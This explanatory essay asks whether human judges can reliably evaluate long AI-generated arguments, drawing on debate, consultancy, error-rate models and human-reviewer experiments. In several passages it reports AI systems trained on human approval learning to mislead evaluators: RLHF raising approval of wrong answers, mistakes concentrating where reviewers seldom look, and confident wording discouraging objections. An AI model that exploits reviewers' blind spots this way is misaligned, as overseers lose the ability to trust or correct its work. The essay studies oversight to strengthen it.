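# Can human judges evaluate AI arguments that depend on very long chains of reasoning?

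## What does it mean to judge an argument too long to check in full?

Scalable oversight is the area of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In most proposals, one or more AI systems present their reasoning and a person judges it, though some experiments use a weaker AI model as the judge. This approach can only work if judges usually reach the right verdict on arguments that are too long or too technical for them to check line by line.

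Suppose a biologist gives a dataset and a research question to Kosmos, Edison Scientific's AI system for scientific research, and has one afternoon to accept or reject its report. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run involves 42,000 lines of code, 166 data-analysis tasks and 1,500 full papers. Every statement in the final report cites a paper or a piece of code, so the biologist could in principle check everything. But redoing the work would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work, at the rates the paper uses (fifteen minutes to read a paper and two hours for a data analysis). In a four-hour afternoon, the biologist could read sixteen of the papers or redo two of the analyses.

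Accepting the report without checking it is not a good option either. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Among statements that combined literature and data into an interpretation, only 57.9% were accurate.

A step here means one inference or factual claim that a reader can judge on its own, assuming the earlier ones are correct. A Kosmos run contains at least several hundred steps.

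### Why the verdict matters

If the biologist gets it wrong, the result is one bad finding. A wrong verdict during training can do more harm, because developers use human verdicts to shape the AI system itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the first model trains to get high predicted scores. This process rewards true answers only to the extent that people approve of them. In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare it to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist a strong incentive to get lazy.

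In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF did not make the model better at either task, but it made people approve wrong answers more often, by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

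The same pressure could distort a much bigger judgment, whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider a future in which AI agents do most of the research on that question and people accept or reject the resulting safety assessment. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

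The volume of AI output is already a problem for human reviewers. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that it may overwhelm them well before any single piece exceeds expert understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production, so the evidence on whether these methods work comes from experiments and theory.

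### Debate and consultancy

The best-known proposal comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to some limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. Under the original rules, both systems may give the same answer, though most later experiments have assigned them opposite ones. Debate is mainly a training method. Once the systems have learned to debate well, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

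Irving and colleagues use a debate about where to go on holiday to illustrate how a judge can assess an argument without checking all of it. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick it. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer to that.

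A complete case for Bali would be an enormous tree, with every attraction of every destination and every objection and reply. The debate traces one path through it, and the judge need only follow the branch that the debaters still dispute. The judge can ignore the other branches because the debaters choose what to dispute. If Alice had known of a more damaging objection than the passport, she would have used it, so her silence on everything else is evidence that everything else is sound. In theory, this saves the judge a huge amount of checking. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of bits a judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size.

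The debate proposal rests on a claim that Irving and colleagues state but leave to experiment, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For this to hold, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument, and the judge must decide the last disputed statement correctly. The first condition fails when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that both debaters know a long argument is wrong but neither can locate the error. Debate therefore spares the judge from checking most of a long argument, but the judge must still decide at least one step, which may be technical, and see how it bears on the original question.

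Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* to test whether a second debater adds anything. The judge talks to a single consultant, who argues for one of two answers and is equally likely to be assigned the right one or the wrong one. The consultant gets twice the word allowance of a single debater, so the judge sees as much argument per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues describe the set-up as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a non-expert hears from one expert of unknown honesty and has no opposing expert to point out lies.

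A consultant who must lie on every second question is a rather artificial worst case. Real AI advisers are right more than half the time, and nobody orders them to defend an answer they have reason to think false. Beating such a consultant may therefore prove less than it seems to. For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) drops the forced lying, so the only handicap in its single-adviser condition is the lack of a critic.

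### Four kinds of difficulty

People can mean at least four different things when they call an argument "complex", and an argument can be bad in one of these respects but fine in the others.

The simplest obstacle to checking an argument in full is the number of steps. Adding up a thousand receipts takes a thousand steps. A ten-year-old could check any one of them, but checking them all is slow and boring.

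Technicality is how much specialist knowledge a person needs to judge a single step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference: the free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and therefore the free functor is unique. Most people don't know these terms, but Irving and colleagues argue that a judge with basic mathematics can still see that the conclusion follows, provided both debaters accept the premises. They expect readers to feel uneasy about this, which is reasonable because the judge has checked the form of the inference and taken its content on trust.

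An argument can also be hard to judge because a person has to hold too many items in mind at once, which can happen within a single page. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) tested this with graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of the others, so people can't work through the problem one piece at a time. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. The receipts are easy by this measure because the reader only has to remember the running total. A long debate may be harder. Irving and colleagues worry about a judge who faces a hundred statements and can only follow three at a time, even if each statement can be checked in isolation.

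The last is fragility, meaning how many of the steps must all be right. The conclusion of a fragile argument fails if any one of many steps is wrong, whereas a robust argument's conclusion survives errors in some of its steps. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI research agent that claims a majority of the papers in some field support a statistical assumption. Two versions of this argument can be equally long and technical but differ in fragility. If the agent counts 50 supporting papers out of 99, one misread paper can overturn the majority. If it counts 66, the conclusion stands until 17 of those turn out to be wrong.

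The difference is large for a judge who has only one afternoon. Suppose the agent's conclusion is false, and the judge picks sixteen of the supporting papers at random and always recognises a bad one. In the robust case, at least 17 of the 66 papers must be bad, so the judge has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one of them. In the fragile case, one bad paper among the 50 is enough to undermine the conclusion, and if only one is bad, the judge has a 32% chance of picking it.

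In a passage quoted in Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable*, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compares reasoning to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link, and to a cable, which can hold with very thin fibres if there are enough of them and they are closely connected. AI systems produce many chains of reasoning. In one travel-planning run from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent read a nightly room price as the total for two nights. Later checks fixed an unrelated mistake in the food and activities budget but not the room price, and the plan failed.

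The pieces of evidence in an argument can also be less independent than they look. Bowkis and colleagues worry about safety assessments that would combine many pieces of evidence, but those pieces may share methods and assumptions, and may all come from copies of the same model. A single mistake could then affect all of them, and a judge who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

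### Two ways to be wrong, and what to compare accuracy with

A judge can make a false acceptance, which is judging a flawed argument or a wrong answer to be right, or a false rejection, which is judging a sound argument or a right answer to be wrong. A single accuracy figure doesn't show which error the judge is making. If the biologist accepts all 102 Kosmos statements that the scientists checked, the score is 79.4% with no false rejections, but the biologist has accepted all 21 inaccurate statements. In training, a false acceptance rewards a mistake that oversight is meant to catch, and a false rejection teaches the system to avoid a right answer.

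A person can accept a false claim because the check fails to catch it or because they carry out the check incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a separate rate for each. A biologist who confirms only that a cited paper exists may do that check correctly and still accept a false claim about what the paper found.

Accuracy also means little without a baseline. One baseline is guessing, which scores 50% when there are two answers. Another is how accurate the judge's beliefs were beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for roughly half of them to start with a false belief about the general topic. After reading a debate, the judges were right 57.6% of the time. That is not much better than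 guessing, but it is about 16 percentage points better than the 41.3% they scored before the debate. With a consultant, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A baseline also matters because any oversight method will look good if the judges already know the answer.

The third baseline is deference, or agreeing with the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people two-choice questions on medicine, law and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. People scored 55% on their own and 71% after a conversation with a language model. The model alone scored 75%, so the participants would have done better to copy its answers.

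A judge who always defers to the AI is right exactly as often as the AI is. Deferring scored 75% there, and it would score 50% against a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time. As AI systems improve, it gets harder for judges to do better than deferring, but a judge who always defers provides no oversight because they accept the AI's answer whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong is therefore especially informative. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had first read arguments for both answers did better on those questions, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

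### Where the evidence comes from

Many experiments on AI oversight use a design called sandwiching, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) turned into a research programme. Participants who know less than the AI system use an oversight technique to get reliable answers from it, and the experimenters score those answers against answers from people who know more.

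The arguments in these studies are mostly short, and none comes close to the length of a Kosmos run. Carro and colleagues limited each side to three turns of 100 words, so a whole debate fits on a page or two. Michael and colleagues' sessions averaged about 1,000 words, and their main results come from human debaters, many from a university debate team. Recchia and colleagues' participants spent around seven minutes on each question.

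People have also read longer AI-written material, but usually for a different task from judging an argument. Zhang and colleagues had computer science graduate students read failed AI runs averaging 156 recorded steps and mark the earliest step that caused the failure. Pairs of students reading the same run picked the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. These students knew from the start that something had gone wrong, which a judge would not know. But the result cannot isolate the effect of length, because the runs also differ in subject and in what counts as one recorded step.

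The best evidence on very long arguments that end in a verdict comes from older institutions. Juries sit through trials that last for months, often with expert witnesses on both sides, and mathematicians referee proofs that run to hundreds of pages. People wrote most of these arguments, and no training process had selected them for flaws that judges miss, though a good trial lawyer may choose arguments in a similar way.

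## How fast should accuracy fall as an argument gets longer?

Suppose a judge reads every step of an argument and rejects the argument at the first step that looks wrong. Even a careful judge sometimes objects to a sound step. If this happens with probability *f* at each step, independently of the others, the judge accepts a sound argument of *n* steps with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 1%, that probability is 90% for 10 steps, 37% for 100 steps, and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

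A judge who is right about 99% of sound steps will accept only about half of sound 69-step arguments. To accept 90% of sound thousand-step arguments, a judge can make only one mistaken objection in every 10,000 steps.

The judge also has to deal with flawed arguments. Suppose half of all arguments contain exactly one false step, and a judge who reads that step notices the problem with probability *d* = 80%. With *f* still at 1%, the judge's record looks like this:

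| Steps | Sound arguments accepted | Flawed arguments rejected | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 86% |
| 100 | 37% | 93% | 65% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | about 100% | 50% |

As arguments get longer, the judge more often rejects them by objecting to the wrong step, so the third column is less encouraging than it looks. By 1,000 steps, the judge rejects every argument and does no better than chance.

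A judge can reject fewer sound arguments, with fairly little extra work, by checking a step again before rejecting an argument because of it. If the second check is independent of the first, the judge wrongly rejects only one sound step in 10,000, and so accepts 99% of sound hundred-step arguments and 90% of sound thousand-step ones. But the judge must also spot a real flaw twice, which cuts the chance of catching it from 80% to 64% unless the second check is more thorough.

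### Checking a sample

A judge with one afternoon can't read 1,000 steps even once. If the judge checks only *k* of an argument's *n* steps, chosen at random, and the argument has one flaw, the judge catches it with probability *dk/n*, where *d* is the chance of spotting the flaw when checking the step that contains it. With *d* at 80%, a judge who checks 50 of 1,000 steps has a 4% chance of catching the flaw.

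Passing such a check is only weak evidence that an argument is sound. If the judge initially thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, and all 50 steps look fine, that probability drops to about 49%. This assumes that the judge never objects to a sound step. If the judge mistakenly objected to 1% of sound steps, they would reject about 40% of sound arguments and 42% of flawed ones, so a rejection would also be weak evidence of a flaw.

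When a judge samples a fixed number of steps, the chance of catching a flaw falls more slowly with length than the chance that a judge who reads every step will accept a sound argument. Ten times as many steps means a tenth of the chance of finding the flaw, so 0.4% at 10,000 steps. But sampling leads to false acceptances, which are more dangerous than the false rejections that come from reading everything. Rechecking the sampled steps can't correct a false acceptance, because the flawed step wasn't among them.

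Finding a flaw is easier when there are more of them. If ten of the 1,000 steps are false, a judge making the same 50 checks will find at least one about a third of the time, and if fifty are false, about 87% of the time.

This is why robust arguments are much easier to check by sampling. Suppose a conclusion fails only if at least 5% of the steps are wrong. Each random check then has at least a 4% chance of exposing an error whenever the conclusion is false, and if 50 checks find no errors, the judge's doubt falls from 50% to around 11%. Fifty checks are as informative for an argument of 100,000 steps as for one of 1,000, just as an opinion poll needs no more respondents in a large country than in a small one.

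However, a robust argument can contain many errors and still be right. Its conclusion can stand even if 2% of its steps are wrong, but a judge who checks 50 steps will then find at least one error more than half the time. The judge therefore has to estimate how common errors are, which takes more than 50 checks, rather than reject the argument after finding one.

This assumes that flaws are equally likely to be anywhere in the argument. If training has pushed the AI's mistakes into places where judges seldom look, the true catch rate could be well below *dk/n*.

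### Hume on long sums

The same formula applies to whoever wrote the argument. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that, at an average of one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to contain an error. They trace this worry to David Hume.

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume considers a merchant adding up a long account. Nobody thinks the total is certain, and the longer the account, the less certain it is. Removing the numbers one at a time until only two are left never turns a merely probable total into a certain one. And if every single addition were certain, the total would be certain too. Hume concludes that even the addition of two numbers is only probable. His argument applies the survival formula in reverse, inferring from the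 errors in long sums that *f* can't be zero for short ones.

Hume's more famous argument comes a page later. Someone who judges a proof to be sound should lower their confidence to account for how often they have been wrong before. But that estimate is also a judgment and might be wrong, so they should discount again, and then again because the second discount might be wrong too. Hume says that repeating this forever ends in "a total extinction of belief and evidence". The regress comes from repeatedly checking one's own judgment, so it would threaten a one-step argument as much as a long one. Only the passage about accounts concerns length. De Pierris, in *Hume and Descartes on Skepticism with Regard to Demonstrative Reasoning*, also thinks commentators have concentrated on the wrong part, and treats the regress as a corollary of a more interesting argument about deduction at the start of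 the section.

Philosophers have mostly criticized the regress. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes David Stove's opinion that it is "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius". Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, explains what goes wrong. Suppose someone who has solved quadratic equations correctly 95% of the time solves another one. If a mistake would cost £1,000, it is sensible to pay up to £50 for insurance, so Hume is right that some doubt is reasonable. But the 95% is as likely to be too low as too high, so doubting it is no reason to lower it. If the true figure is equally likely to be 90% or 100%, the best estimate is still 95%.

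Some of Hume's defenders reply that each round of doubt makes the estimate vaguer, even if not lower, until it is uninformative. Millican answers that nobody has worked this out rigorously enough to make it mathematically plausible. He also sees no reason to keep adding rounds of doubt, because confidence in a piece of algebra should depend on one's record at algebra, and how well one judges one's own judgment doesn't change that record.

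This seems right, and it doesn't refute the first part of Hume's argument, that long demonstrations deserve less confidence than short ones, by an amount that depends on experience. Hume also describes two ways to regain confidence. Mathematicians grow surer each time they recheck a proof, and surer still when their friends approve it, while merchants lay out their accounts in a way meant to make the total more reliable than the accountant. How well these methods work depends on whether the second check can go wrong in the same way as the first.

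### Are the mistakes independent?

A judge's mistakes at different steps usually aren't independent. A judge who misunderstands a definition will probably make a mistake every time it comes up, while one who understands it may make none. Suppose the judge has a 2% chance of mistakenly objecting to each step in half of all sound arguments, and no chance of doing so in the other half. The average is still 1%, but the judge accepts 57% of sound hundred-step arguments, compared with 37% if the chance were 1% in every argument. Accuracy falls more slowly with length when mistakes cluster, because several mistakes in one argument do no more damage than one.

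Rechecking helps less when readers tend to miss the same flaws. Two readers who each notice 80% of flaws will together notice 96% if their errors are independent, but only 80% if they miss exactly the same ones.

In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) tested small language models on logic puzzles about imaginary categories, with statements such as "every impus is temperate". They took correct chains of one to five deductions, the longest containing up to 13 statements, reversed half the statements, and had models with 3 to 8 billion parameters mark each one true or false. As the chains grew, the share of statements the models marked correctly hardly changed, but the share of chains in which they marked every statement correctly fell steadily.

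Kim and colleagues' search method needed the right final answer, which a judge doesn't have, but they also trained two models to work without that answer. One marked 95.6% of statements correctly on chains of three deductions and 95.5% on chains of five. Without the training, the same model scored 66.3% and 66.5%. If mistakes were independent, a checker that is right about 95.5% of statements would get all 13 statements in a one-page chain right 55% of the time, and one that is right about 66.5% would do so about once in 200 attempts.

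The errors here were planted and the steps were very uniform, which is about as close as an experiment can get to the simple model. A judge needs to get every step right only to accept a sound argument, because one correctly identified flaw is enough to reject a fragile one.

### Do more steps make people less accurate?

Real arguments mix easy steps with hard ones, which weakens the link between length and accuracy. A sound argument might have five hard steps, each with a 10% chance that the judge wrongly objects, and 95 routine steps, each with a one in 10,000 chance. The judge would accept this argument 58% of the time. Almost all of the risk comes from the five hard steps, so adding another 900 routine steps would only lower the acceptance rate to 53%.

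Psychologists disagree about what makes a deduction hard. *Deductive Reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 1999) reviews the main theories and uses this example: if the test is to continue, the turbine must be rotating fast enough; it isn't; therefore the test is not to continue. The failure to draw this conclusion probably contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. Martin Braine and Lance Rips argue that people reason by applying formal rules one after another. On this theory, people reach the conclusion by supposing that the test continues, inferring that the turbine is rotating fast enough, noticing the contradiction, and then dropping the supposition. That takes more steps than reasoning forwards from "the test is to continue" to "the turbine is rotating", which would explain why people find it harder.

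Johnson-Laird's own theory is that people imagine the situations in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion holds in all of them. They have to hold these situations in working memory, which can store only a little information at once. A long argument is risky on the rule theories because each extra inference is another chance to make a mistake, but on Johnson-Laird's theory a short argument could cause more errors than a long one if it requires people to consider many possibilities together.

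The experiments give some support to both. *Reasoning Processes in Propositional Logic* (Strannegård and Ulfsbäcker, 2009) compared how long people took to classify logical formulas with the number of steps in the shortest proof, using a proof system built to imitate human memory limits. The two were strongly correlated, at 0.89 for formulas that are always true and 0.87 for the rest, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

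In one small experiment, proof length predicted how long people took to answer better than whether they were right. In *Reasoning About Truth in First-Order Logic*, Strannegård, Engström and colleagues (2013) showed ten computer science students 50 pairs, each made up of a small network of coloured dots and a logical sentence about it. The students had to decide whether the sentence was true, and they got 74% of the true sentences and 67% of the false ones right. The shortest proofs ranged from 4 to 38 steps. Proof length correlated with response time at 0.49 for true sentences and 0.76 for false ones, but with accuracy at only −0.21 and 0.13. The number of negations in a sentence correlated more strongly with accuracy, at −0.33 and −0.56.

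Two items show how weakly accuracy was related to the number of steps. One sentence meant that a dot is yellow exactly when it has a link to a yellow dot. Its shortest proof had 38 steps, and six of the ten students got it right. Another meant that whenever one dot has no link to a second, the second is yellow. Settling it took five steps, and only two students got it right.

Results from ten students on proofs of a few dozen steps can't show what happens at 1,000 steps. The proof lengths also come from a computer's search for the shortest proof, which may not be the one the students used. But the two results together suggest that extra length slows people down before it makes them less accurate, at least at this scale. If so, how well a judge copes with a longer argument may depend on how much time they have.

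There is better evidence that the difficulty of a single step can overwhelm people. *How many variables can humans process?*, the experiment in which people were reduced to guessing on five-way interactions, controlled for the amount of material. Participants matched graphs to verbal descriptions, some of them about whether people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. The key comparisons were between two simpler interactions and one more complex one, with the same number of bars on the page and about as much text. The participants were 30 academics and graduate students used to reading this kind of data, so lack of training doesn't explain the result either.

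In the simple model, this means that *f* and *d* aren't constants. A single step that relates too many things at once can ruin the verdict on even a very short argument. People seem to have some idea when this is happening, so a judge who is lost may be able to say so. When the University of Queensland (2005) announced the results, it reported that confidence dropped along with performance.

The exact limit is still in dispute. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* reports that young adults can relate at most four entities in a single decision. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) compares a theory that allows four units with one that allows seven. Both numbers are small compared with the number of premises in a long technical argument.

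Memory for separate items also gets worse as they accumulate. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing a word that hadn't been on it. If something similar happens with arguments, a judge on page 40 would remember that the argument had established some bound, but attach it to the wrong quantity. Turning back to the page that established the bound should help a lot, if the judge realises they need to.

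### Tired readers

The simple model also assumes that the judge is as alert at step 900 as at step 9. Suppose instead that the chance of noticing a flaw starts at 80% and halves every hundred steps. A judge who reads all 1,000 steps would then catch a randomly placed flaw only 12% of the time. The judge would do as well by reading only 144 steps, if the chance of noticing a flaw stayed at 80% throughout. The halving rate is made up, but any steady decline limits what one person can achieve by reading further, so it makes sense to divide a long argument between several readers.

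Hume thought that strain affects belief as well as attention. He says that an argument that would convince people in history or politics has little influence on them in metaphysics, even when they understand it perfectly, because the effort of following it interferes with belief. On that view, a tired judge would tend to reject sound arguments. It seems just as likely that a tired judge would stop looking for problems and accept every argument. Either way, accuracy falls faster than the simple formulas predict, but a judge who accepts everything is much worse for oversight.

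### Shortcuts through the structure

Few good arguments are a single line of steps that a reader must follow in order. People can divide a problem into parts and handle them one at a time, or compress several ideas into one. *Planning Following Stroke*, a study of how brain injury affects planning, gives velocity as an example of compression. Velocity is distance divided by time, so it relates three quantities, but a driver reading a speedometer only has to think about one.

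Compression can save a judge a lot of work. If 750 of an argument's 1,000 steps belong to results that the judge has independent reason to trust, any flaw must lie in the other 250. Fifty checks among those 250 catch it 16% of the time, compared with 4% when the checks are spread across all 1,000. But compression also hides the details of the trusted results, so a judge who treats a theorem as a single fact may not notice that the argument applies it where its conditions don't hold.

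Structure helps even more when it provides several routes to the same conclusion. A chain of 200 steps with an error rate of 0.1% per step fails 18% of the time. If the same number of steps is split into two independent routes of 100, either of which is enough, both fail only 0.9% of the time. *Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) proves more generally that confidence in a mathematical claim should keep growing as distinct lines of reasoning support it, as long as each line is more likely to hold up if the claim is true than if it is false.

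Viteri and DeDeo looked for this kind of structure in real proofs. They took 48 proofs written in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof in a formal language, and added four works by people: Euclid's geometry, Apollonius on conics, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They mapped which claims each claim depends on. Most claims depend on a few others, but a small number support hundreds of times more claims than the average one does.

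Next they modelled a reader who has a 1% chance of error on each link. Belief in a claim rises if the claims beneath it, or the claims that follow from it, look true. Average belief in the four-colour theorem, whose network has 12,407 claims, was 98.9%. A simple chain of that length would have essentially no chance of being free of errors. Spinoza had the lowest average belief of the 52, at 90.6%.

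In networks of the right shape, then, a bigger argument becomes easier to believe, not harder. This effect disappears in a simple chain or in a tree with limited branching, where no claim has more than one route to it. But the model is about confidence, and Viteri and DeDeo say it describes false beliefs as well as true ones. Disbelief can spread through the network as easily as belief, though they find that tightly connected groups of claims act as firewalls, so a reader can settle one part without resolving the rest.

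The risky part for a judge is the support that runs backwards from conclusions to premises. This support is often reasonable. For example, mathematicians learn more from a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 about whether their axioms are good than about arithmetic. But a plausible conclusion can also make bad steps look fine. Viteri and DeDeo mention a famous theorem about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a solid. Proofs of the theorem had gaps for a long time, partly because the steps seemed so obviously true that people neglected flaws in the more basic claims.

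## How well do people find errors in AI-written reasoning?

The two unknowns in the simple model are how often a judge notices a false step and how often they object to a sound one. Several experiments have measured something close to these rates by asking people to check AI-written reasoning with no second AI to argue against it.

People do well when the reasoning is short and easy. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested 50 people from university classes on GPT-5's solutions to school maths problems, reasoning puzzles and factual questions. The solutions averaged 3.8 steps. The researchers planted one error in some of them, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, and asked participants to point to the step that contained it. When they read the solutions as plain step-by-step text, participants picked the right step 95.5%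 of the time and reported an error in 7.7% of the solutions that had none.

A false alarm rate of 7.7% is fine for a four-step solution, but it equals about 2% per step. At that rate, a judge would accept only about one in eight sound hundred-step arguments.

Lim and colleagues also compared six layouts of the same solution and found that more structure didn't help. When the solution stated a plan and then carried it out, participants found the step with the error only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms 19.2% of the time. When it split the problem into sub-questions, they found the step 90.5% of the time and raised false alarms 20.8% of the time. Yet the plan format was the most popular overall, and more participants chose the sub-question format than any other as the best for locating errors.

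Each participant judged each format only once, so the differences in false alarms reflect the judgments of only a handful of people. The test was also fairly lenient, because each participant saw the same problem worked six times and could compare the versions.

### Missing premises

Readers can't point to a missing premise the way they can point to a wrong calculation, because it isn't on the page. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and description of a social situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the model's reasoning. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact. In the rest, they had removed an important premise, added a contradiction or made up a detail. They asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

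Participants said something was wrong for 69.0% of the contradictions, 66.3% of the made-up details and only 39.4% of the omissions. They also said this for 15.5% of the reasoning that had no errors, so some of the correct answers were probably luck. If 15.5% of people would object to anything, only about 28% of the others noticed the omissions.

Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in the unedited reasoning of six AI models. But every argument leaves something out, and a reader may reasonably think that a missing step was too obvious to write down. A checker who objects to every gap isn't much use either. When Park and colleagues told an AI model to look specifically for omissions, it caught 90% of them but also objected to half of the intact reasoning.

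A judge who samples steps from a long argument and checks only whether each one is true can miss an omission, because all the sampled steps may be true. To find the omission, the judge has to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones, which means reading those too.

Participants were also more likely to report an error when the reasoning used tentative words like "might" and "perhaps" (50.4%) than when it used confident words like "definitely" and "obvious" (40.5%). They trusted the model about equally in both cases. Training on human approval could easily reward confident wording, since it leads to fewer objections.

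People who agreed with the model's verdict reported fewer errors in its reasoning. Agreement may have made them less likely to notice errors, as it did with the gaps in proofs about the Euler characteristic. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who found an error had good reason to stop agreeing.

### Do experts do better?

Expertise ought to help when individual steps are technical. For *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of AI-written and human-written solutions with known errors, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had experts review AI arguments about law, surgery and Lojban one sentence at a time. The arguments averaged between 10 and 13 sentences. Other experts then repeated the task on 20 arguments per subject, and the researchers compared their verdicts with those of the original reviewers:

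| Subject | Flawed sentences caught | Sound sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Law (one expert) | 82% | 3.6% |
| Lojban (one expert) | 87% | 1.2% |
| Surgery (majority of three clinicians) | 90% | 8.5% |

If a sentence counts as a step, these are estimates of *d* and *f*. By these estimates, the simple model's 80% detection rate is slightly too low, and its 1% false-alarm rate is also too low. If mistakes are independent, a judge with the Lojban expert's false-alarm rate would accept 89% of sound ten-sentence arguments but only 30% of sound hundred-sentence ones. A judge with the clinicians' rate would accept 41% of the short arguments and almost none of the long ones.

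The true error rates are probably higher, because the comparison left out the 16% to 20% of sentences on which the original reviewers had disagreed, and those are likely to be the hardest.

Experts also notice that something is wrong more often than they can say what it is. The legal experts caught 82% of the flawed sentences but correctly identified the problem in only 59%. This may not matter for a single verdict, but a judge who rejects a flawed argument for the wrong reason is right by luck and may misjudge the next one.

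Experts did much worse on medical exam questions that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 usually got them wrong. Clinicians, most of them British general practitioners or trainees, read GPT-4's full answer, could look things up online, and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. They accepted 92% of the right answers but also 56% of the wrong ones, and identified the actual problem in only 34% of the flawed answers.

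The doctors' verdicts were correct 57.7% of the time. GPT-4 was wrong on 160 of the 222 questions in this comparison, so a doctor who rejected every answer without reading it would have been correct 72% of the time. Some of the doctors' mistakes may reflect differences between British practice and the American exam the questions came from.

A warning helped only some of the clinicians. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told them that GPT-4 got only 20% of these right. One doctor, who answered every question, then agreed with GPT-4 58% of the time, down from 69%. The others, who shared the questions between them, agreed with it 54% of the time both before and after the warning.

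Programmers, by contrast, were right 98.4% of the time when they judged whether short programs solved a stated problem, and they accepted only 2.2% of the programs with bugs. They had to support each verdict with test cases, which gave them a way to check a program without relying on following its logic, whereas doctors have no equivalent way to check a diagnosis on paper.

Programmers lost this advantage when they had to judge an explanation of a program rather than the program itself. Some explanations were right about whether the program worked but contained bad reasoning. Programmers identified the flaw in only 26% of these, although low agreement among the experts suggests the task was partly ambiguous.

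### Does it help to see the reasoning?

If people can't solve a problem themselves, reading the AI's reasoning might help them judge its answer, or it might just persuade them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with 125 high-school graduates and problems in maths, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The researchers split them into five groups of 25, which saw different material alongside the answer:

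| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the model's full reasoning raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points but did not raise their acceptance of wrong ones. A one-sided explanation raised both. The paper concludes that reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right, which overstates the data for the full reasoning.

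Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so most of these differences, including the apparent benefit of seeing arguments for and against, could be due to chance. The clearest result is that people accepted around half of the wrong answers whatever they read.

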